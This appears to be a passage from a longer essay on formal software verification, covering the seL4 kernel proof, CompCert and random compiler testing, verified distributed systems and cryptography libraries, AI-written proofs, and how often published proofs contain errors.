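An encryption scheme or network protocol with a correct proof can still fail in use, because the proof is about the design and a programmer may code the design wrongly. Software verification proves theorems about the program itself. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers in Australia proved correct in 2009 using Isabelle. They had no earlier informal proof to check, but they found errors in the code, the design and the specification, all of which competent people had written and partly tested.

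### What the theorem covers

An operating system kernel controls which program runs next, which memory each program may use and how programs exchange messages. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) It runs in the processor's most privileged mode, where the hardware places no limits on it, so a fault in the kernel can damage anything else on the machine. Designers of microkernels reduce this risk by moving as much code as possible out of the kernel. In seL4, almost all device drivers run as ordinary programs, which leaves a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

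Gerwin Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe a proof that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows, a property called functional correctness. (This is a different Klein from the one who surveyed nine conference papers.) The proof assumes nothing about how user programs behave, so it covers malicious ones too. It also implies that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists other common faults that the theorem excludes, such as buffer overflows and memory leaks. All of these results depend on assumptions about the hardware and some unproved code.

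### From specification to C

The proof connects three descriptions of the same kernel:

1. The abstract specification gives the effect of each operation without explaining how the kernel achieves it. It takes 4,900 lines of Isabelle.
2. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The developers wrote it as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into 13,000 lines of Isabelle.
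3. The C code is what actually runs. Programmers wrote it by hand from the prototype, to make it fast, and another tool read it into Isabelle.

A mistake in the formal model of C would be serious, because the theorem might then be about a program that behaves differently from the real one. The translation of the Haskell prototype doesn't carry this risk, since nobody runs the prototype and the theorem doesn't mention it.

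The team proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that every step the lower one can take matches a step the upper one allows. Let R(s, σ) mean that a lower-level state s and an upper-level state σ represent the same situation. Whenever R(s, σ) holds and the lower system can move from s to s′, the upper system must be able to move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. If the two systems start in matching states, the upper one can then always reach a state that matches the lower one's. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

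The simplest system call to follow is yield. A thread (a single line of execution in a program) calls it to give up the processor so that the kernel can choose what runs next. Suppose threads A and B are ready to run and thread C is waiting for a message. A and C have high priority, and B has low priority.

- The abstract specification allows the kernel to choose A, B or the idle thread, which does nothing.
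- The executable specification searches a list of queues, starting with the highest priority. If it comes to thread C first, it finds that C isn't ready, removes it from the queue and moves on to A.
- The C code carries out the same search with pointers and linked lists.

A is one of the choices the abstract specification allows, so the first match holds. The C code must also choose A, because the executable specification allows only one result.

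The search is difficult to verify because it relies on every queue entry referring to a real thread. If another operation deleted a thread but left its entry in the queue, the search would read memory that now held something else. The team therefore had to prove that every kernel operation, including those unrelated to scheduling, keeps the queues valid. They proved more than 150 such invariants, which accounted for about 80% of the work in the first of the two refinement proofs.

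The example also shows how little an abstract specification may require. A kernel that always chose the idle thread would satisfy the abstract rule but never run a program. Only the second refinement proof rules out such a kernel, by proving that the C code carries out the priority search.

### Bugs in the C code

*Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 160 bugs in the C code, 16 found before verification and 144 during it. A slide in Heiser's (2009) talk *8,700 LoC 1 Microkernel 0 Bugs* lists the 16 separately but gives 160 for C "during verification". The slide probably mislabels the figure for all C bugs, because its total of 460 includes about 150 bugs in the design and about 150 in the specification, which leaves only 160 for C.

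| Where the bug was | When people found it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| C code | Before verification | 16 |
| C code | During verification | 144 |
| Executable design | During verification | About 150 |
| Abstract specification | During verification | About 150 |

The 144 bugs found during verification amount to about 17 per thousand lines of C, or about 19 excluding the 1,200 lines of unverified boot code.

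The kernel's C code was closer to a good draft than to a published proof, so its density of 17 hidden bugs per thousand lines can't be generalized to trusted software or compared with error counts in mathematics. The programmers had written the first version in two or three weeks. Student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another type of processor had exposed the 16 early bugs. The proof exposed nine times as many, but lengthy testing would have narrowed the gap.

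Most of the 144 bugs were simple. Programmers had made typing errors, misread the executable specification, or changed one part of the code and forgotten to update another. In one case, the ARM interrupt controller returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was active. Most of the code handled this correctly, but one check compared the result with zero, so the kernel would have treated 255 as an active interrupt. Klein and colleagues report that none of the bugs at this stage involved a flawed algorithm, because the first refinement proof had already dealt with those.

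Many of these simple mistakes could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. A typing error in a written proof is usually a harmless misprint, but a compiler translates the wrong symbol as written, which can make the program dangerous.

### Errors in the specification

The specification, which is supposed to be the standard of correctness, was wrong about 150 times. People had written both the specification and the detailed design that the first refinement proof compared it with. If the design could do something that the specification did not allow, the proof could not be completed, and someone had to decide which of the two was wrong.

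This proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Klein and colleagues attribute about half of these changes to bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest to making the proof easier. Half of 300 matches the slide's figure of 150 for the specification, but half of 200 is 100, which is lower than the slide's 150 for the design. All these numbers are rough, and some flaws probably required changes to both documents, so the slide's two figures probably don't add up to 300 separate errors.

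The errors at this stage were more serious than those in the C code. Some operations did not check input from user programs. Others had a side effect partway through that broke an invariant elsewhere in the kernel, or assumed something that was not always true at that point.

The second refinement proof, between the executable specification and C, exposed limits in the C code that the specifications had omitted, such as the maximum size of address space identifiers. It led to 34 changes that added such limits to the specifications. If a specification lets a user choose any identifier but the code has room only for small ones, the code will not match the specification for large ones. The code could not reasonably accept every number, so the team added the limit to the specification.

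Refinement cannot expose every error in a specification. The proof fails if the specification requires too much, but it can succeed when the specification requires too little, as with the scheduler that could always idle. It can also succeed when the same error appears at every level. Klein and colleagues acknowledge the cynic's objection that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code in the same notation and uses simpler concepts, so it is easier for people to examine.

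They and others later also tested the specification by proving security properties about it. These include integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that it cannot learn information without permission. Such properties are much closer to what a user wants from a kernel than a description of each system call is. If the specification had allowed one program to overwrite another's memory without permission, the integrity proof would have failed even though the C code followed the specification.

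### What the proof leaves out

The "0 Bugs" in the title of Heiser's talk had an asterisk and the note "Conditions apply". In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware, cache management and boot code were correct.

They have since removed only the first of these assumptions, and only for some types of processor. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes an automatic proof that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody needs to trust the compiler or the linker, which joins the compiled pieces together. This proof relies partly on automated solvers that offer less assurance than Isabelle.

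seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the others. It also explains that some devices can write directly to memory and could overwrite the kernel, so users must either leave such devices out or verify their drivers. In addition, the proof relies on a partly informal argument about how the kernel reaches its own memory. On this point, the page tells readers, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

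The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak. The seL4 team knows this is false, because the model leaves out timing. For example, reading data from a cache is faster than fetching it from main memory. By timing its own reads, a program may be able to tell which parts of the cache another program has used, and from that infer something secret. The proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not timing leaks. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors under the same published assumptions.

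Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only certain configurations. The version for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, such as those in cars, had no proof of functional correctness until June 2026, when Proofcraft finished one for RISC-V processors.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. In that time, people found defects in unverified configurations, including the multicore version. Even in verified configurations, they found small defects in every class of code that the proof omitted, including boot code and code that relied on assumptions about the compiler or the hardware. Testing of CompCert, a verified compiler, showed a similar contrast between verified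 and unverified code.

This record comes from the project itself, and it counts only departures from the specification as functional correctness defects. A feature that works as specified but surprises its users does not count. The absence of such defects is therefore good evidence that Isabelle and the model of C were reliable, but weaker evidence that the specification was right. The project still tests verified code, partly to see whether the specification describes what the developers intended.

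### The cost

The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years. The proof accounted for about 20 of these, roughly the same as Flyspeck. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, including the Haskell prototype. The team estimated that building and verifying another similar kernel would take eight person-years, about twice a standard estimate for building one without a proof.

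The amount of code involved in a later change was a poor guide to how much work the change required. The team designed and wrote one new system call in a day and adjusted the proof in less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

Comparisons with conventional certification are less certain. Heiser put the cost of the verification at $6 million, against $87 million for certification to a high industry standard. The second figure assumes $10,000 per line of code. Trustworthy Systems gives a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line, which would lower the cost of certification to $8.7 million and the saving from $81 million to $2.7 million.

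### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported proofs for many more programs, but of a much weaker property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

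Each fuzz test implies that no input will crash the program. The researchers turned these claims into formal statements about the compiled programs, and Claude wrote proofs for Rocq's kernel to check. The statements cover every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could never try them all.

The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that it produced 180 million lines of proof. The original seL4 proof was 200,000 lines, but people wrote it by hand, so the difference in length is a poor measure of the two tasks' relative difficulty.

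Claude found bugs before it could complete some of the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says there were hundreds and that fuzzing had missed them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These bugs are in one way better evidence about trusted software than the 144 in seL4, because people had been using and fuzzing the libraries, and some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. But nobody can compare their density with seL4's without an exact count and the size of the code. Claude also wrote patches for the bugs, and where a proof needed a patch, the proof applies only to the patched version.

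EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover only 239 fuzz-test entry points, not everything the libraries do. Each proof shows that a test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). It assumes a fixed amount of memory, a program that does one thing at a time, and a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Claude could not prove some of the researchers' targets, so the 123 libraries are the successes, not a random sample.

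A library that returned a wrong answer would still pass a fuzz test unless the test happened to check the answer. A calendar program that put 30 days in February could satisfy a theorem of this type. Such mistakes are called logic bugs, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The seL4 theorem does rule out wrong answers, at least where the specification defines the right one.

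Claude proved richer properties in two smaller parts of the project. It proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, meets the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how the language behaves. To test that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

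In November 2026, Google DeepMind and Google went further, using AI agents to prove properties such as authentication for the unmodified machine code of the Signal encrypted messaging protocol's reference implementation (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which Lean's kernel checked. The trusted base includes about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules.

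## The CompCert compiler and what testing found in verified software

seL4's good record in use comes mostly from the people who built it. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, faced outsiders who spent years trying to break it. Tests of CompCert and other verified software show which errors remain after a proof assistant has accepted a proof.

### What CompCert's theorem promises

A compiler translates a program written in a language such as C into instructions for a particular type of processor. Its front end reads the text and works out what it means. The middle end rewrites the program to make it faster, for example by moving a calculation out of a loop if the result is the same every time. The back end chooses the processor's instructions and which values to keep in registers, the few storage places the processor can reach fastest. A mistake at any stage can turn a correct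 program into a faulty one, and the programmer will find nothing wrong in the source code.

Xavier Leroy, CompCert's main developer, and his colleagues wrote most of the compiler in Rocq and proved it correct there. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) states the theorem: if CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, the resulting assembly code (a readable form of the processor's instructions) has the same observable behaviour as the original.

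Both conditions matter. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, just as a scheduler that always idled would satisfy seL4's abstract specification. Undefined behaviour is anything for which the C standard sets no requirements, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) note that several compilers treat (x + 1) > x as always true, yet also turn the largest integer plus 1 into the smallest. The standard allows both. CompCert's model of C is stricter and makes the sum wrap around, so the theorem covers such a program. The model still leaves some behaviour undefined, such as dividing an integer by zero, and the theorem does not cover programs with such behaviour.

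The proof also covers only part of the compilation process, from a data structure that represents the C program to one that lists assembly instructions. By 2022 it had been extended to much of the parser and the type checker. Unproved code still helped interpret the source text, expanded certain compound instructions and printed the resulting assembly code. A separate assembler and linker then produced the executable program.

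### Random programs and eleven compilers

Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, to find bugs in compilers. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Each program prints a checksum of its global variables, and if one compiler's output differs from the others, that compiler is probably wrong. This method would miss a bug that every compiler shared, but they never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

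The hard part was generating programs with only one correct output. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several results. Csmith builds a program piece by piece, tracking what each pointer may refer to and which variables the program may have read or changed. If a new piece could break a rule, Csmith discards it and tries another. It also adds run-time checks, such as functions that do arithmetic without overflowing.

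In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 were in GCC, including 25 that GCC's developers gave the highest priority. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others wrongly. For example, the version of GCC shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

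CompCert was no exception at first. One function that it got wrong returned the value of

−1 <= (1 && x).

The expression in brackets is 1 if x is nonzero and 0 otherwise, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. The code CompCert generated for PowerPC processors returned 0. The comparison should use signed numbers. If the numbers are treated as unsigned, the 32 bits that represent −1 represent 4,294,967,295 instead, and the comparison is false. This bug and five others like it were in the unproved front end.

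Two further bugs involved the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, which limits it to 32,768. The model omitted this limit, so the proof allowed the instruction. The assembler rejected it, so no faulty program resulted. These two bugs are more interesting than the six in the front end because the proof covered the step where they occurred but relied on a wrong description of the processor.

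By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, even after about six CPU-years of testing. Testing revealed none of the middle-end bugs found in every other compiler.

Csmith's creators had designed it mainly to stress the middle end, so it severely tested the part of CompCert that the proof covered best. It tested other parts less thoroughly, since it generated no floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions. CompCert may also have had fewer bugs because it optimized less than GCC and LLVM. A later test by John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, gives this explanation some support. He ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and compared the results with those of GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, both with optimizations turned off. CompCert made no detectable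 mistakes, GCC made one and Clang made none. CompCert's advantage was that it got the programs right while optimizing them. Regehr expected GCC and Clang to miscompile a few programs in a million with their optimizers on.

Leroy replied that Csmith had also found "nasty missing cases" in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. These failures don't violate the theorem, but they might still be a problem for users.

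### Where CompCert can still go wrong

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the theorem's assumptions in CompCert and two variants. One variant, CompCert-KVX, adds optimizations and support for the KVX processor.

| What the proof relies on | A bug found there |
|---|---|
| The model of C and the code that reads the source text | CompCert confused two variables with the same name and reserved 3 bytes instead of 4 |
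| The model of the processor | In CompCert-KVX, the model said that a certain read from an invalid address returns 0, but it could return other data |
| Unproved code that expands compound instructions | An instruction to copy a block of memory could produce wrong code on four types of processor |
| Unproved code that prints the assembly text | CompCert-KVX printed "and" for "nand", which is its opposite |
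| Algorithms outside Rocq that CompCert calls | None known |
| Rocq and its translation of CompCert into a runnable program | None known to have caused wrong code |

Another printing bug put the operands of some multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. The order matters because 2 × 3 + 4 is 10, but 2 × 4 + 3 is 11. Programs rarely use these instructions, so the bug went unnoticed for a long time.

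External algorithms pose a subtler danger. CompCert calls an ordinary program to decide which values go in which registers, and treats its answer as a suggestion that it may check. But Rocq assumes that a function always gives the same output for the same input. If an external function returns a counter and adds 1 to it at each call, one can prove in Rocq that two calls return equal numbers, although they never do when the program runs. Monniaux and Boulmé thought this was unlikely to cause a problem in CompCert.

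They also found errors that had done no harm yet. Some compound instructions use a register as scratch space and destroy its contents. The formal model lists the registers each instruction destroys, and on three types of processor the lists were incomplete. Apparently no program went wrong, because CompCert never kept anything important in the unlisted registers. But a developer could have added an optimization that kept important values there, proved it correct, and ended up with a compiler that generates wrong code. The bug in Hales's Java program was similarly harmless until he reused the program.

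None of the problems that Monniaux and Boulmé list was in the verified parts of CompCert. Most were in the last step, which prints the assembly code. For this step, a programmer has to write tedious code for hundreds of cases and keep it consistent with a separate file. Monniaux and Boulmé note that academic researchers worry more about axioms and about Rocq's translation into runnable code, where nobody had found a bug. Ordinary testing of the printing code would probably do more good.

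Combining two verified programs can introduce errors. Heiser gave this as a reason not to compile seL4 with CompCert, since nobody could be certain that the two proofs relied on the same assumptions about C.

### Three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several machines provide one service and keep copies of the same data in case one fails. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and ran it with a tool that simulated network faults and disk errors. They found 16 bugs. Eleven involved the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three were in the tools that ran the verification.

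A bug in Chapar shows how a correct proof can fail to protect a user. One client stores "NA" under a certain key, then replaces it with "Request". A second client reads the request and stores "Reply" under another key. The network then delivers the first update again, and a server applies it again. A third client now sees the reply but finds "NA" where the request should be, which Chapar is supposed to prevent. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. But the proof assumes a reliable network, and they had built the shim layer on UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages.

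The other shim bugs also had ordinary causes. For example, Verdi saved a copy of its data after every 1,000 events but erased the old copy before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no shim bugs.

One problem with IronFleet was that its specification did not require the server to carry out a request only once if a client sent it twice. The code did this, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers did not regard this as a bug because they had never meant the specification to include that guarantee. IronFleet's build tool also reported success if the proof-search program crashed, even when the program being verified asserted something false. The copy of the proof-search program supplied with IronFleet did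 crash because it came with incompatible libraries.

None of the 16 bugs was a mistake in a protocol. The closest was in a Verdi function that Rocq had generated from proved code. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing requests called itself so many times that it ran out of memory and crashed the server. The proof covered what the function returns but not how much memory it needs. Proved code therefore did fail, although it did not violate any property that the developers had proved.

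To see what kinds of bugs verification might prevent, Fonseca and colleagues also sorted about 550 bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Twelve concerned protocols, with at least one in each system, so even mature software still has such bugs. Storage accounted for 230 and management tools for 160. The proofs had dealt with the part hardest to reason about, but most of the reported bugs were in parts that none of the three projects had tried to verify. The team warned against comparing the totals with those for the verified systems, which were prototypes with far fewer features and users.

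### A compression library in Lean

AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In April 2026 the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attempt to break the library. The post's author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code had been verified, then left Claude to test it. Sixteen fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times over about 19 hours.

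They found two faults. The first was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. This code accepted any file size recorded in the archive. A 156-byte archive could list contents of several exabytes, and the program would run out of memory trying to allocate space for them.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. It holds this total in 64 bits, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and copies in as much of the file as it can read, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. When the post appeared, the fault affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

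The fuzzers found no memory faults in the proved code, and the post compares this with CompCert. The comparison is a little generous, because Csmith checked whether compiled programs gave the right answers, while the fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory errors. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, even if nothing has been proved about the program. The test is therefore stronger evidence about Lean as a programming language than about the proof that decompression recovers the original data.

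### The dispute over libcrux

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Karthikeyan Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with HACL*, a verified cryptography library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and add 1,800 lines of unproved C. Most of the bugs that Bhargavan describes were in those 1,800 lines. Twice, however, the specification was wrong. The developers had proved that the code matched it, so they had to change the code as well as the proofs.

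Bhargavan was defending libcrux, a newer library that the company Cryspen was developing. In late 2025 people had found a bug in its unverified substitute for one processor instruction. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) reports that the bug produced wrong encryption keys and invalid signatures on some Arm machines. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published further vulnerabilities. Bhargavan replied on 12 February that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

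The firm answered the same day with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which uses the name CE Labs for Cryspen. It describes three errors in the formal material for ML-KEM, the encryption standard. The simplest was in a formula for expanding a compressed number x of d bits. To round to the nearest whole number, the formula should add half the divisor before dividing and discarding the remainder:

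(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d.

The specification added 1664 instead, which is the right number for the reverse operation, where the divisor is 3329. With d = 1 and x = 0, it gave 832 when the answer should be 0. According to the post, the two formulas disagree on every input for the values of d in use, but both give 0 when d = 11 and x = 0. A second formula left out a required transformation. The third error was a lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, fit in a single bit.

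A proof checker should have rejected these errors. The two wrong formulas did not match the running code, which was correct, so no proof that they matched could have succeeded, and the lemma was false. Symbolic Software reports that the build system accepted the relevant proofs by default without checking them, while the project's status page listed the modules as verified. That is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's earlier statement that every change must pass verification before the developers accept it. If Symbolic Software is right about the build system, Bhargavan's claim holds only because this code was never verified.

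Five days later Symbolic Software (2026) began reporting problems in libcrux's implementation of ML-DSA, the standard based on Dilithium. In two cases the running code departed from the standard, and Cryspen fixed both in March. The third problem was a false axiom about a multiplication instruction, and it is the most troubling of the errors in the formal material. A proof assistant accepts axioms without proof, so running every check would not have exposed it.

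In *Verification Theatre*, the firm's founder, Kobeissi (2026), counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unproved code and four were in specifications or proofs. One of the nine was a message counter that could wrap around to zero and reuse a number that must never repeat. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, but the two projects differed widely in how clearly they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically. libcrux was still a pre-release library, as Bhargavan stressed, so it may not be typical of verified cryptography.

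### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that the idea of verifying programs rested on an equivocation between algorithms and running programs. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a chain of physical causes, and a proof can only describe a model of it. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility". Program verification was already forty years old by then. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) dates Alan Turing's proof of a small program to 1948.

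Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer had misunderstood the goal, since verification was never meant to provide an absolute guarantee. Fetzer later protested that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. The two sides were closer on the main point than their tone suggests, since neither believed that a proof could guarantee the behaviour of a physical machine. They left open how much a proof about a model is worth in practice, which people can test.

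The tests support Fetzer's premise. CompCert's model of the PowerPC allowed an instruction that the processor does not have, Chapar's proof assumed a more reliable network than the one Chapar ran on, and Verdi's proof did not account for the limits of memory. But six CPU-years of testing found no failures in CompCert's middle end on real processors, while every other compiler tested had middle-end failures. This is evidence that we can learn a good deal about real programs from proofs about models.

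Fetzer's distinction between logic and physical causes also does not explain where the errors were. The faults described here were in ordinary code that nobody had proved correct, in descriptions that nobody had compared closely enough with the real thing, and in proofs that nobody had run, with none of them in hardware that failed to work as designed. People can correct all of these. After the Csmith reports, Leroy extended CompCert's proof to cover the conversions between integer types that had caused trouble in the front end. There will always be some description of the outside world that only observation can check, and Leroy has also used Csmith this way, to test CompCert's formal model of C.

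## How often trusted proofs are wrong, and how badly

Nobody can test the mathematical literature a million times and count the failures, as Csmith could with a compiler, so estimates of how often proofs are wrong have to come from a few formalization projects, published corrections and, since 2025, AI models that read papers in bulk. The formalization projects are better evidence of how bad the errors are than of how common they are.

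### The cases side by side

The table uses the severity scale introduced earlier, on which an error can be fatal even if a corrected version of the claim holds.

| What people checked | Earlier review | Errors found | Did the main claim survive? | How the errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem | Publication | 1 fatal | No | Another mathematician's counterexample |
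| Voevodsky's lemma on motivic cohomology | Seminars in several places | 1 repairable | Yes | Lectures that went through every step |
| Kepler conjecture, 2006 text | Twelve referees, who read an earlier version | 3 gaps, 1 repairable, 41 smaller | Yes | Rewriting, for the largest gap |
| Liquid tensor theorem | None by a journal | 2 repairable, 1 imprecision | Yes | Lean |
| Bound for the Morse lemma | Publication | 1 repairable | Yes | Formalizing in Isabelle |
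| Divided powers, 1965 | Publication and decades of use | 1, between a gap and repairable | Yes | Formalizing in Lean |
| Higgs stability criterion, 2006 | Publication and twenty years of citation | 1 fatal | Only with an added condition | Formalizing in Lean |
| Tao's inequality | None yet | 1 repairable | Yes | Lean |
| Four colour theorem, 1995 version | Publication | None reported | Yes | – |
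| Odd order theorem | Publication and two rewritings | "A few", ungraded | Yes | Formalizing in Rocq |
| Nine programming-language papers | Conference reviewers | Fatal in 5 papers, smaller in 4 | The essential contributions did | Examples and random tests |
| Chord protocol | Publication and heavy citation | Several fatal | Only after a redesign | Modelling, by hand and in Alloy |
| OAEP encryption | Publication and wide acceptance | 1 fatal | For RSA, but not in general | Study by hand |
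| Dilithium signatures | Publication and selection by NIST | 1 repairable | Yes, with a weaker bound | Formalizing, and a second group |
| OCB2 encryption | Publication and an ISO standard | 1 fatal | No | Rereading by hand |
| seL4 kernel | Limited testing | 144 bugs in the C code, more in the design and specification | Only after repairs | Isabelle |
| CompCert compiler | A machine-checked proof | Several, outside the proved parts | Yes, within its assumptions | Random tests and code reading |

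People have formalized, or tried to formalize, seven of the pure mathematics theorems in the table, and all seven survived. Most of the fatal errors concern designed systems, such as protocols and encryption schemes.

People found several of the fatal errors, and the largest gap in the Kepler proof, without a proof assistant. But a proof assistant rejects every unjustified step, which may be why Lean exposed errors that are easy to miss, such as a zero denominator and an infimum that no element attains.

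### Four different rates

People who ask how often proofs are wrong may mean errors per page, the share of papers with any error, the share with a false lemma, or the share with a false main theorem. The results for the 2006 Kepler text differ greatly across these measures. Its main theorem is true, but it has 45 corrections, or about one for every five or six pages if it was 250 pages long, like Hales and Ferguson's first submission. Whether it has a false lemma depends on how one counts Lemma 9.7, which lacked the assumption that a set is not empty.

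The rate of incorrect proofs is easy to confuse with the rate of incorrect theorems. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who has long argued for more careful proofs, said in a few talks that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. He apologized in *Errors in Proofs* (2019) because he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

*Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport 2022) uses 84 reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which covers articles after they are published. Bergman read the papers unusually closely. Lamport counts 28 papers with a serious error (a third) and 11 with an incorrect result (13%). An incorrect result need not be the main theorem, so the rate of false main theorems could be lower than 13%.

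The sample is small, comes from one reader's specialty, and depends on Lamport's judgement of which mistakes were serious. He is somewhat reassured that he counted the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and reached 17 errors both times. But in the second count he classed a borderline review as error-free to make the totals match, so the agreement is weaker evidence that his judgement was consistent.

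A main theorem can be false as stated only because it omits an assumption. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives formal statements of the main results of 50 papers published since 2020. Seven of those papers omitted an assumption without which the theorem is false. One theorem bounds a positive probability by a multiple of log ℓ, which is 0 when ℓ = 1. Another, by Manjul Bhargava, is about polynomials of degree n and fails when n = 2. A third, by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao, omits the condition that a certain set must be nonempty, which was also missing from the claim about greatest elements.

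14% of these main theorems in a leading journal are false if read literally. No specialist would read them that way, and Browning and colleagues call essentially all of the slips trivial. On the severity scale they are closest to misprints, because a competent reader can supply the missing condition. Anyone who publishes an error rate needs to say whether it is based on the literal reading or the specialist's.

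### Which proofs people formalize

No project in the table chose its proofs at random. Hales and Gonthier chose famous theorems, which attract more scrutiny than ordinary ones and so probably contain fewer undiscovered errors. Gonthier's team also worked from books that presented a cleaned-up version of the odd order proof. Scholze, however, chose a proof because he doubted it, so it was probably more likely than an ordinary proof to contain an error.

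*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool for authors to formalize their own work, which its developers tried on three of their papers. It reports that gaps usually leave the main conclusions intact. That may well be true, but authors know what they meant and are unusually well placed to fix a broken step. An outsider stuck on the same step may not be able to tell whether the theorem is false or merely hard to formalize.

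Lists of completed formalizations are also biased in a subtler way, because nobody can finish formalizing a false theorem without changing its statement. A formalizer who attempts one may publish a counterexample, as Tooby-Smith did, but may also give up and leave no record of the attempt.

Reporting also distorts the evidence, because people say little about errors when a project is uneventful and seldom write up small repairs. According to Paulson (2015), in *Gap in the original Hales-Ferguson proof of Kepler*, most gaps found by formalizing are steps the author thought obvious, and a few are overlooked degenerate cases. Stories about errors therefore probably exaggerate how often formalizing reveals something remarkable, while lists of finished projects omit the theorems that failed. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so one cannot correct for them.

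### Published corrections

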